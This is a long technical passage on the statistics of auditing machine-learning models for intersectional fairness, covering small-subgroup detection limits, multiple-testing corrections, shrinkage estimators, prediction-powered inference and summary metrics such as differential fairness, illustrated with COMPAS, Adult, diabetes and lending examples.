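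### What a fixed threshold gets wrong

Auditors often skip intervals and flag any gap above a fixed size. Ferrara and colleagues compared their procedure with a fixed threshold of 0.1 (10 percentage points) on Adult and on COMPAS, which contains records of US criminal defendants. They split each dataset at random 20 times, each time training a model on two-thirds of the people and auditing it on the rest.

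In one small COMPAS subgroup, the gap was above 10 points in every split, so the 10-point threshold would have flagged it each time, but the intervals were wide enough to include zero. In another, the threshold flagged a disparity in about half the splits, depending only on who landed in the test set, while the size-adaptive procedure never found one. In one large Adult subgroup, the threshold missed a disparity because the gap was below 10 points, even though the subgroup had enough people to rule out chance.

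In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes many of the alarms in small groups as "essentially noise". That goes a little far, because an interval that includes zero usually includes some large gaps too. The alarms lacked support, but some may still have been right. The 20 splits also aren't 20 independent checks, since they reuse the same people.

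The choice of 30 as the cut-off seems to matter little. Across all splits and subgroups of Adult, the procedure found 1,097 disparities with a cut-off of 30 and 1,098 with a cut-off of 10. It found 1,159 with a cut-off of 1, where it used the large-sample test on nearly every group.

Testing for a gap of exactly zero creates the opposite problem in very large groups. With half a million people in each of two groups, a gap of 0.2 percentage points can be statistically significant, though few people would call it unfair. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets in advance. They applied this test to COMPAS risk scores, which are meant to predict reoffending. Among defendants labelled high risk, they found with 90% confidence that the share who reoffended was at least 2.51 percentage points higher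 for Black defendants than for white defendants. This counts as a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3, so the auditor should fix and justify the tolerance before seeing the results.

### The smallest disparity a test can detect

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how many people in a small group the model must refuse before their test can detect a disadvantage. The number depends on the model's overall refusal rate. If the model refuses 30% of the population, the test can detect a disadvantage in a group of 10 only when the model refuses at least 6 of them. The minimum rises to 8 if the model refuses 40% of the population, and to 9 if it refuses half.

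If the model refuses 90% of the population, a group of 10 is too small to show that the model refuses that group more often, even if it refuses all 10. The group needs at least 35 people, and the model must have refused them all. As a rough calculation, if everyone has a 90% chance of refusal regardless of group, the model would refuse everyone in a group of 10 about 35% of the time, and everyone in a group of 35 about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵). A two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% for error in each direction, so 35 refusals are roughly the minimum.

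Under-selection is hard to detect in small subgroups when most people are refused, as with jobs, grants and other scarce opportunities. The diabetes model refers only 20% of patients for extra care. If it referred none of the nine members of a subgroup, the auditor could not distinguish this from chance, because a subgroup of nine referred at the same 20% rate would also have no referrals about 13% of the time. The test therefore cannot detect under-referral in any of the eight subgroups with fewer than 10 people, even if the model refers none of their members.

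Favourable treatment is easier to detect in these settings. With a 90% refusal rate, three approvals in a group of 10 would be enough for the Bayesian test to show an advantage. An audit of scarce opportunities could flag several small groups as favoured and none as disadvantaged, simply because the test can detect only advantages in groups this small.

### Testing many groups at once

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no true disparity. If an auditor runs 32 independent tests on a perfectly fair model, one for each subgroup in the diabetes data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. With the 2,592 subgroups in Himmelreich and colleagues' European example, the auditor should expect about 130 false alarms.

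The published version of the size-adaptive procedure tests every subgroup at the same significance level and does not correct for the number of tests, although *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a 2026 follow-up, describes it as doing so. Even without a correction, false alarms can explain only a small part of the procedure's results on the Adult dataset. Five races, four age bands and two sexes give 89 groups when any attribute can be left unspecified, or at most 1,780 tests over 20 splits. If there were no disparities, about 89 of those tests (5%) would raise an alarm, but the procedure raised 1,097.

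The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32 tests and a 5% significance level, each p-value must be at or below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the audit, called the *family-wise error rate*, at or below 5%. The correction also reduces *power*, the chance of detecting a real disparity. The table shows this loss for a gap that a single test would detect 80% of the time.

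| Number of tests | Level for each test | Standard errors needed | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 80% |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 3.16 | 36% |
| 2,592 | 0.00002 | 4.27 | 7% |

To get back to 80% with 32 tests, the auditor would need about twice as many people in each group.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee but loses less power. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps for a fairness audit. For each of the m groups, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no disparity. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than (k/m) × 0.05, and flags every group up to that rank.

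Suppose the five smallest p-values among 32 subgroups are those below, and all the others are above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0031 |
| 3 | 0.0050 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0063 |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0016 | 0.0078 |

The auditor would flag all five groups without a correction, two with Bonferroni and four with Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg includes the third-ranked group, which misses its own limit, because the fourth-ranked group meets its limit.

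Even this milder correction makes violations harder to detect in small groups. Tang and colleagues simulated an audit of 1,000 people in 26 groups, or about 38 people each, in which every group's disparity exceeded the tolerance. When the excess was a fifth of a standard deviation, their stricter test with Benjamini–Hochberg found 12% of the violations, whereas an ordinary uncorrected test would find about a third. When the excess was half a standard deviation, the corrected test found 91%.

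A more sensitive test, meant for early screening, found 46% of the violations when groups exceeded the tolerance by a fifth of a standard deviation. But when every group was exactly at the tolerance, so that none violated it, the test wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of simulated audits, compared with 5% for the stricter test. It may suit a team deciding where to collect more data, but it would be a poor basis for a public accusation.

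### Bounds that hold for every group at once

The Bonferroni correction is more cautious than necessary when groups overlap. An unusual sample of Black women, for example, affects the results for Black women, for women and for Black people. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use the bootstrap to account for this overlap. They aim to produce lower bounds on disparity that are all correct at the same time with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

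In outline, the auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then measures how far each group's disparity has moved from its original estimate, and records only the largest change across all groups. After hundreds of repetitions, the auditor finds the margin that 90% of these largest changes stay within, and subtracts it from every group's estimate.

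In this form the method fails, because tiny groups swing so wildly that they determine the margin for everyone. Cherian and Candès therefore weight each group's movement by its size and then rescale the result. The lower bound becomes

estimated disparity − t × s / (the group's share of the data)²,

where t is the margin from the bootstrap and s is a scaling factor. For groups above a chosen share of the data, 1% in their experiments, s makes the margin shrink with the square root of group size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below 1%, the margin widens much faster. The six Hispanic women over 80 are 0.12% of the diabetes sample. Their margin would be about 69 times as wide as that of a group at the 1% mark, so the bound would be useless for them.

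The rescaling recovers a good deal of power for larger groups. In one simulation, the groups were ranges of a single input variable, and the task was to certify those where a model's error was acceptably low. With 400 data points, the unscaled bounds certified 15% of the ranges that truly qualified, and the rescaled bounds certified 43%. With 1,600 points, the figures were 38% and 74%. The rescaled bounds' guarantee is only approximate in small samples. With 100 to 400 points, the rescaled 90% bounds were all correct in only 81% to 85% of trials.

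For a single comparison on COMPAS, the method gives a lower bound of 1.87 percentage points on the gap in reoffending among defendants labelled high risk. Tang and colleagues got a bound of 2.51 points and present it as an improvement, but the two analyses used different numbers of defendants (2,525 and 2,174). Their method also assumes that the error in white defendants' rate is negligible, which is doubtful because that rate comes from the same fairly small dataset.

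Cherian and Candès use their strict bounds only to certify that a model performs adequately. To flag possible harm, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because they consider a false flag less serious than a false assurance of fairness. They applied it to 6,781 COMPAS defendants, looking for combinations of race, sex and age whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. A false positive is a defendant whom COMPAS labelled high risk but who did not reoffend. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, they flagged nearly every subgroup under 25, and found that the high false positive rates among Black defendants were concentrated in the young.

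### Why finding no gap does not show equality

All these corrections make it harder to report a disparity, so an auditor who tests more groups will tend to be less likely to detect a problem in any one of them. Someone who reads "no significant disparity" as "fair" will then judge the model most favorably for the groups with the least data. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between subgroups in how often the diabetes model missed patients who later returned to hospital. The intervals were very wide, and they concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the subgroups differed.

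The same mistake can affect a summary score. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For the 1,522 Black people in Adult, whose large-sample interval runs from −13.0 to −9.7 points, the excess is 9.7 points. This stops noise from counting as unfairness, but it gives the same score to a group the model treats equally and a group too small to test. If an auditor averaged the measure over all subgroups, as the paper suggests, adding more groups that were too small to test would improve the average.

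To support a claim of equality, an auditor needs a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any gap that would matter. Suppose a hospital wants to show that a group's TPR is within 5 percentage points of everyone else's. Even if the measured gap is zero and the comparison rate is known exactly, the hospital needs about 385 group members with a positive true outcome when the TPR is near 50%. At a base rate of 10%, the group must have about 3,850 people. At that rate, the 620 women over 80 in the diabetes data would include about 62 patients who returned to hospital, enough to measure the group's TPR only to within about 12 points.

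## Can data from other groups improve the estimate for a small one?

The surest way to measure a small group is to collect more data on it, but even very large datasets can include too few of its members. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using about 50,000 hospital admissions. Three-quarters of the groups defined by one characteristic had enough patients for an adequate test, compared with 31% of groups defined by two characteristics and none of those defined by three.

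An auditor who can't get more data on a small group can use results from other groups. A model's results for women, for Hispanic patients and for people over 80 are evidence about Hispanic women over 80, even if the test set contains only six of them. *Shrinkage* pulls a small group's noisy result towards a value predicted from other groups.

### How far to pull

The usual formula comes from a 1979 model by the statisticians Fay and Herriot. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI systems:

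estimate = w × (group's own result) + (1 − w) × (value predicted from other groups)

w = between-group variance / (between-group variance + sampling variance)

The sampling variance is the square of the group's standard error. The between-group variance measures how far groups' true results tend to be from their predicted values. If true results are usually close to the predictions, or if a group's own result is very noisy, w is small and the estimate depends mostly on the prediction.

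Suppose true approval rates typically differ from their predicted values by 5 percentage points, which makes the between-group variance 25. A group of 10 people and a group of 1,000 both have a measured approval rate of 30% and a predicted rate of 50%. The sampling variances below assume a true rate near 50%.

| People in the group | Sampling variance | w | Estimate | Typical error before | Typical error after |
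|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 9% | 48% | 16 points | 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 91% | 32% | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

The typical error for the group of 10 falls by more than two-thirds. But an auditor who ignored those ten people and reported only the prediction would have a typical error of 5 points, so the ten people's own results contribute almost nothing. The improvement depends on the assumption that groups stay close to their predictions. Kawano and colleagues warn that a poor model of how groups are related does the most harm to estimates for small groups, because these rely most on data from other groups.

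### What to pull towards

The simplest prediction is the average of all groups. A more informative one adds up the usual differences for each attribute, so the prediction for Black women over 60 combines those for Black people, women and people over 60. In *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) recommend this additive prediction for health research because it will probably be closer to each group's true value, although they note that nobody has yet tested this rigorously in simulations.

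Their practice dataset contains simulated blood sugar readings for 33,000 people in 384 groups. The between-group variance is 9.33 around the overall average but only 0.80 around the additive predictions. For a group of 10, using the additive predictions instead of the overall average cuts the weight on the group's own data from 51% to 8%. The additive prediction is better for a group that follows the general pattern, but if a group departs from that pattern, its own data does little to correct the estimate.

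Borrowing data from other groups is usually worthwhile when samples are small. *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* compared methods on 192 simulated groups. In its smaller samples, separate estimates for each group did poorly, and an additive analysis that ignored intersections beat most alternatives, but not the kind of shrinkage model that Evans and colleagues describe. In larger samples, such as 50,000 people (about 260 per group), nearly all the methods that allowed for intersections beat the additive analysis.

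### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues developed a version for disaggregated evaluation that uses the data to determine how much to borrow and from which groups. In their diabetes example, the method describes each of the 32 subgroups with 42 yes-or-no indicators, 10 for the individual races, age bands and sexes and 32 for the subgroups themselves. It also uses seven averages for each subgroup that might explain differences in performance, such as the average number of hospital stays in the previous year.

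The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the model's performance in each subgroup separately.
2. Estimate the sampling variance of each result. Because a separate variance estimate for a tiny group would be unreliable, the method estimates one variance per person from all the groups and divides it by the group's size.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the subgroup results from the indicators and averages.
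4. Report the regression's fitted value for each subgroup instead of the raw result.

The regression in step 3 is a *lasso*, which charges a penalty for every coefficient it uses. It minimises

Σ (fitted value − measured result)² / sampling variance + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients),

where the first sum runs over subgroups. Dividing by the sampling variance makes the regression fit large groups more closely than small ones. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so a subgroup gets its own adjustment only if that improves the fit enough to pay for it.

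λ controls the size of the penalty. At λ = 0, the 32 subgroup indicators can reproduce every raw result exactly, so no subgroup's estimate draws on data from the others. With a very large λ, all the coefficients become zero and every subgroup gets the same weighted average. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, fit the regression on nine, check it on the tenth, and repeat until they have checked it on every part.

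To test the method, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew each subgroup's true result. They then drew 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions and estimated six measures, including selection rate, accuracy and false negative rate. The table compares the five estimators.

| Method | How it estimates a group's result | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Uses the group's own data only | Much larger errors than the shrinkage methods in small groups; reliable intervals |
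| James–Stein | Pulls every group towards the overall average by the same proportion | Close to structured regression; no standard way to calculate intervals |
| Empirical Bayes | Pulls small groups further, using the weight w above | Slightly the best for groups of more than 25; no standard way to calculate intervals |
| Model-based metrics | Models the scores that the AI system produces, then derives the measure | Less accurate than the three shrinkage methods; intervals too narrow |
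| Structured regression | Fits the penalised regression above | Tended to be best for groups of 25 or fewer; intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, and still reliable |

The gains were largest in groups of 25 or fewer. Narrowing an interval by 20% is useful, since an auditor would otherwise need about 56% more data to do it, but the interval for a group of six would still be too wide to be informative. The intervals' reliability is also an average over all the subgroups, so they could contain the true value 95% of the time overall and still miss it much more often for one unusual subgroup.

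### Is the harm more than the sum of its parts?

With structured regression, an auditor can also test a narrower version of Crenshaw's claim that racism and sexism together do more harm than the sum of the two. The auditor fits one regression with indicators for race and sex only, and another that adds terms for their combinations. The auditor then uses a *goodness-of-fit test* to check whether the extra terms reduce the errors by more than chance would explain. For these tests, Herlihy and colleagues use ordinary regression without the lasso penalty.

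If a speech recogniser makes 5 more errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 3 fewer for women, an additive model predicts 2 more for Black women. If the measured excess were 8, the separate effects of race and sex would not account for the other 6. In the invented lending example, they account for none of the harm. The true positive rate (TPR) is 80% for each sex and each race, so the additive model also predicts 80% for Black women, but their actual rate is 50%.

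Herlihy and colleagues applied the test to speech recognition systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, using data that Allison Koenecke and colleagues published in 2020. They compared *word error rates*, the number of words substituted, left out or wrongly inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. Black men had the highest rates, followed by Black women, white men and white women. Structured regression kept that order but moved the estimates for Black men and white women towards the middle.

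The test found an extra intersectional effect only when it treated each of the 4,282 audio snippets as independent, although they came from just 105 people. That analysis gave strong evidence of an interaction between race and sex (p-values below 0.001), but it overstates the evidence because snippets from the same person tend to have similar error rates. When the researchers averaged each speaker's snippets first, race and sex each mattered (p-values below 0.003), but the evidence for an interaction disappeared. They conclude that the data support additive harm and leave open whether race and sex also interact.

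The same kind of test can check for more ordinary explanations, such as poor audio quality in one group's recordings. In the diabetes data, clinical differences did not fully account for the variation in selection rates, false positive rates or accuracy, and race, age and sex still improved the fit. Herlihy and colleagues point out that an ordinary explanation doesn't reduce the harm, though it may suggest a fix, such as better noise reduction.

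They also tried the tests on artificial outcomes whose causes they knew. When only white middle-aged patients had lower values, the test detected the interaction (p = 0.002). When age and race had separate, additive effects, it correctly found no interaction (p = 0.089). But it also showed a very strong interaction between age and race when the outcome depended only on how many diagnoses patients had. An auditor who went straight to the interaction test would have reported an intersectional harm that did not exist. One who added terms one at a time would probably have stopped before that test, because neither age nor race had improved the fit.

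Evans and colleagues stress that failing to find an interaction is no evidence about whether people at an intersection have distinctive experiences. Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale, since effects that add up in percentage points may not add up in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses.

### Adding unlabelled data and machine-made labels

An auditor often has data on many people in a small group but knows the true outcome for only a few. A hospital may have risk scores for a thousand patients but confirmed diagnoses for only twenty of them. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also uses the other 980. It requires several models that predict the same outcome. The method finds clusters in the models' scores, uses the cases with known outcomes to match clusters to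 outcomes, and estimates the probability of each outcome for everyone else. It then repeatedly draws outcomes from those probabilities and averages the performance measure over the draws.

One test of the method used emergency hospital records from the Boston area, with 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled patients. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, the method cut the error in subgroup estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. The best competing method, which recalibrates each model's scores, cut it by about 3.0, 2.4 and 2.2, so the difference between the two was small except for sex. The benefit also shrinks as more labels become available. In the main experiments, error was 5.6 times lower with 20 labels but only 1.6 times lower with 100.

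These groups were each defined by a single attribute, and there is reason to expect larger errors at intersections. The method learns one relationship between scores and outcomes from everybody, then applies it to each group's scores. Suppose 60% of all patients with certain scores become critically ill, but 80% of Black women with those scores do. The method would assume 60% for Black women too, so it would underestimate the number the auditor wants, which is how many critically ill Black women the model misses.

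*Prediction-powered inference* guards against this by checking a sample of the machine's labels within each group. Suppose an AI grader marks 70% of a chatbot's 500 answers to older women as correct. People check a random 20 and find that the grader overstated accuracy by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 65%. The method works even if the grader is biased, but a correction based on 20 answers is noisy.

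Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that averaging the corrections across groups biases the results if the grader's errors differ between groups. They use the other groups only to learn how the grader's scores translate into human ones, and still make the final correction with the group's own labels, so their intervals don't depend on the groups being alike. This improves on the best existing method for a single group only if the relationship between machine and human scores is curved, because the existing method already captures a straight-line relationship.

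Kawano and colleagues also shrink the corrected estimates, which they call *prediction-powered smoothing*. (*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) uses the same kind of weight and adjusts the amount of shrinkage to the quality of the machine's predictions.) In one test, they estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of benchmark task, with about 27 graded questions each. The typical error fell from 8.2 percentage points to 5.9 when they used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and grouped related tasks. Shrinking towards the overall average without this information barely helped.

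That last result seems to conflict with the diabetes experiment, where James–Stein and empirical Bayes did well by shrinking towards a plain average. The likely explanation is that an average is a good estimate only when the values being averaged are similar. The diabetes model's performance differed little between groups on several measures, but a language model's accuracy on mathematics is a poor guide to its accuracy on following instructions.

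In a second test, they estimated users' satisfaction with chatbots across 63 combinations of language model and conversation type. For the quarter of combinations with the least precise raw estimates, smoothing narrowed the average interval from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point scale. Neither test involved demographic groups, so it is still unclear how much the method would help in a fairness audit.

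Kawano and colleagues also used the satisfaction data to show what happens when graded cases aren't sampled randomly. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be graded, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The estimates were biased, and collecting more grades narrowed the intervals without removing the bias. Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this either, because the cases used to correct the grader come from the same skewed sample. Many companies review conversations because somebody complained or a filter flagged them, and their audits would have the same problem.

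### Can shrinkage hide the group that matters?

The main objection to shrinkage is that it treats an unusual result in a small group as probably noise, while intersectional audits exist because some small groups really have unusual results. Evans and colleagues note that if all the very small groups belong to one minority, shrinkage will pull that minority's estimates closer to the general pattern than anyone else's.

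Defenders can reply that the estimate always uses the subgroup's own result. That result gets more weight as the subgroup gets larger, and structured regression includes a separate indicator for every subgroup. With enough data from the subgroup, the estimate converges on the true value no matter how wrong the prediction was.

The lending example shows how much data can be needed. The additive prediction for Black women's TPR is 80%, and the measured rate is 50%. The table again assumes that groups' rates typically differ from their predictions by 5 percentage points, and that the measured rate stays at 50% as the sample grows.

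| Creditworthy Black women in the data | Weight on their own result | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 75% |
| 200 | 67% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 51% |

With 20 women, shrinkage reduces a 30-point shortfall to 5 points and removes the evidence of harm. The ordinary 95% interval for the raw rate runs from 28% to 72%, which excludes 80%, but the interval for the shrunken estimate runs from about 66% to 84%, which includes it.

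The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 5 points, a figure the auditor would in practice estimate from all the groups together. As a result, the more unusual a group is compared with the others, the less weight its own result gets. If the lender has only the four groups in the example, Black women's own result makes the groups look more varied, and the empirical Bayes formula gives them an estimate of about 65%. If there are 384 groups and all the others match their predictions exactly, one group that is 30 points off adds so little to the between-group variance that its own result gets a weight of about 2%, and the estimate is 79%.

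Structured regression works a little differently because it uses the lasso. If the other coefficients stay fixed, a subgroup's own coefficient remains at zero until the subgroup's result differs from the prediction by more than a cutoff. The cutoff is inversely proportional to the group's size, so a penalty that gives a cutoff of 5 points for a group of 100 gives one of 50 points for a group of 10. If each group's result were 30 points below the prediction, the estimate would include none of that shortfall for the group of 10, 25 points of it for the group of 100, and 29.5 points for a group of 1,000.

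The reply holds for groups of hundreds or thousands, but not for the tiny groups that shrinkage is meant to help. Reported accuracy can hide this because it is usually averaged over groups. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) explicitly aims for the lowest average squared error across subgroups, and a method can achieve that while making the estimate for one exceptional group much worse.

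Some newer methods limit how much they borrow from other groups. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school test results by state and race, found that a standard shrinkage model gave precise but overconfident estimates. The paper's alternative borrows less when it is unclear whether the groups are alike. In simulations where the groups were alike, its wider intervals contained the true value more often, especially for the smallest groups.

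A simpler precaution is to publish the raw results as well. Evans and colleagues suggest a supplementary table with every group's size, observed result and shrunken estimate. Shrunken estimates are useful for describing the overall pattern or deciding where to look next, but an auditor shouldn't use one to clear a model when the group's raw result points to serious harm. In the lending example, an auditor who sees 10 approvals out of 20 should find more creditworthy Black women and test the model on them.

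### What can a real gap mean?

Even a precisely measured gap between groups doesn't show that the model is at fault. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible model will generally perform unequally if the groups differ.

For example, suppose half the patients in each of two groups will return to hospital. In group A, the medical records separate patients clearly, so half have a 90% risk of returning and half have a 10% risk. In group B, the records are less informative, and the risks are 60% and 40%. A model that predicts these risks exactly and flags everyone above 50% will have a TPR of 90% in group A and 60% in group B. The gap harms group B, but retraining won't close it because the predictions are already as good as the records allow. The hospital would need better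 information about group B's patients, and it should find out why their records are worse.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest a way to separate such causes. The auditor reweights the whole population to resemble the subgroup on chosen characteristics, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the subgroup. If the gap disappears after matching on the model's inputs, differences in those inputs can explain it. If the gap remains, the same inputs may imply different outcomes in different groups, and adding group membership as an input may help.

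In a comparison of racial and ethnic groups in US census survey data, differences in inputs explained much of the variation in performance when the model predicted income. They generally didn't explain it when the model predicted who had public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity to the inputs for that task improved predictions for nearly every group. But matching people on their inputs can't show that a model is fair. A badly trained model that ignores group membership may treat people with the same inputs alike and still perform poorly for one group, for example because it learned little about the kinds of inputs common in that group. The gap would disappear after matching, although a better model could have reduced it.

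Selection is harder to handle because the data may contain no sign of it. If a lender's loan officers used to demand stronger applications from Black women, the Black women with repayment records are unusually creditworthy, and a model may look more accurate for them than it would be for all Black women who apply. Pfohl and colleagues show that both ordinary disaggregated evaluation and their controlled version can fail in such cases unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how people entered the data. Shrinkage can't supply those assumptions, since the other groups' records come from the same loan officers.

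## How should results for many groups be summed up?

An auditor comparing the 32 subgroups in the diabetes data has 32 true positive rates (TPRs) and 496 gaps between pairs of them. That is too many numbers to read for each of a dozen candidate models, so teams usually reduce them to one score. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) calls such a score a "meta-metric" because it measures the spread of other metrics. The choice of score can determine which model looks fairest, and most of these scores exaggerate unfairness when groups are small.

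### The main summaries

The table shows common summaries of the TPRs in the invented lending example. The TPR is 50% for Black women, 87.5% for Black men, 83% for white women and 77% for white men, and 80% overall.

| Summary | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum difference | Highest TPR − lowest TPR | 37.5 points |
| Largest gap from everyone | Largest absolute difference between a group's TPR and the overall TPR | 30 points |
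| Worst-group performance | Lowest TPR | 50% |
| Average gap | Sum of absolute gaps between all pairs of groups ÷ number of pairs | 19.8 points |
| Min-max ratio | Lowest TPR ÷ highest TPR | 0.57 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | ln(highest TPR ÷ lowest TPR) | 0.56 |

Comparing each group with everyone has a built-in slant. Wang and colleagues point out that it tends to show minorities as the exceptions, because the majority has the most influence on the overall rate. Suppose 90% of creditworthy applicants belong to a group with a TPR of 85% and the rest to a group with a TPR of 75%. The overall rate is 84%, so the majority is 1 point away from it and the minority is 9. Comparing each group with the simple average of the two rates, 80%, would put both 5 points away. (Kearns and colleagues also multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, which gives small groups even less influence.)

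Worst-group performance ignores how well the model does for other groups. One advantage is that the score can't improve just because the model gets worse for another group. By contrast, the maximum difference would shrink if the lender began refusing more creditworthy Black men, even if no more Black women got loans. The min-max ratio has the same flaw. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) proposes this ratio in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, but Rawls wanted to improve the position of the worst-off, which the worst-group rate measures more directly.

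The average gap between pairs of groups uses every group's result, but it can hide one badly treated group. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) warns that this problem gets worse as the number of groups grows. If one group has a TPR of 50% and all the others have 80%, the average gap is 15 points with four groups and 1.9 points with 32. The maximum gap is 30 points in both cases. The paper therefore proposes reporting the average alongside the maximum and the variance of the gaps.

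### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, measure disparity with ratios instead of differences. A model is ε-differentially fair if, for every possible outcome and every pair of groups,

e^(−ε) ≤ (one group's probability of the outcome) / (the other group's probability) ≤ e^ε.

The score is the smallest ε that satisfies this. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest group probabilities of an outcome, using the outcome for which this ratio is largest. A score of 0 means equal treatment. A score of ln 3, or about 1.1, means that one group could be three times as likely as another to get a loan. The measure started from the "80% rule" in US employment guidelines, which treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 80% gives an ε of 0.22.

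The original definition uses selection rates. The lending model scores 0.59 on those because it approves 49% of Black men and 27.5% of Black women. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extends the definition to other measures, including the TPR, which gives the 0.56 in the table.

A ratio depends heavily on which outcome the auditor counts. Creditworthy Black men are 1.75 times as likely as creditworthy Black women to be approved, but creditworthy Black women are four times as likely to be refused (50% against 12.5%). Counting refusals as well would raise the score from 0.56 to 1.39. The difference is 37.5 points for either outcome. But a difference can make a serious disparity in a rare outcome look trivial. If a scheme accepts 2% of one group and 1% of another, the gap is only 1 point, although one group is twice as likely to be accepted.

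Foulds and colleagues prove that a model's ε for the finest subgroups is also an upper limit on its ε for every coarser grouping. The reason is that a marginal group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so it can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. They illustrate this with invented university admissions:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 88% |
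| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 72% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | |

Within each race, the university admits gender A more often, yet it admits gender B more often overall, because most applicants of gender A belong to the race with the lower admission rate. The ε is 1.51 for the four subgroups, 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone. By limiting ε across the 2,592 subgroups in Himmelreich and colleagues' European example, an auditor could therefore limit the disparity among all the coarser groups without checking them separately. The maximum difference has the same property. However, a low ε for the coarser groups doesn't guarantee a low ε for the subgroups. In the lending example, the ε for TPRs is zero for both sex and race, even though the subgroups' TPRs differ.

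Ratios are also unreliable for tiny groups. If the model approves nobody in a group of six, the lowest rate is zero and ε is infinite. Foulds and colleagues offer a smoothed version, which adds a small number α to the count of each outcome. The group's approval rate becomes 1/8, or 12.5%, with α = 1 and 1.6% with α = 0.1. If the comparison is a large group with a 45% approval rate, ε is 1.3 with α = 1 and 3.3 with α = 0.1, so the tiny group's score depends more on α than on the model.

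A related measure is the model's ε minus the training data's ε, which shows how much disparity the model adds. On the Adult census data, an ordinary classifier had an ε of 2.12, which means that one group was about eight times as likely as another to get some prediction. That ε was 0.21 higher than the data's, so the model had made the disparity about 23% larger. Foulds and colleagues call this measure more politically conservative because it treats any inequality already in the data as acceptable.

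### What the maximum difference hides

Wang and colleagues compare a model whose true positive rates for three groups are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 with one whose rates are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. The maximum difference between groups is 0.7 for both models. But if each group has 100 creditworthy applicants, the first model rejects 190 of the 300 and the second rejects 150.

The other summaries barely distinguish the two models either. The worst-group TPR is 0.1 for both and ε is 2.1 for both. The average gap is also the same, at 0.47, because with three groups it is always two-thirds of the maximum difference. The largest gap between a group and everyone differs only slightly (0.43 and 0.40). The simplest way to distinguish the models is to count how many groups fall below a minimum acceptable rate. With a cut-off of 0.5, two groups fall below it under the first model and one under the second.

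The maximum difference also can't show whether a group faces harm beyond the separate effects of race and sex. Suppose a model has TPRs of 80% for white men, 70% for white women, 70% for Black men and 60% for Black women. A second model has 80% for the first three groups and 60% for Black women. Both have a maximum difference of 20 points, but only the second harms Black women in a way that the separate effects don't explain. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera similarly say it is unclear whether statistical measures of intersectional fairness detect discrimination that is unique to an intersection.

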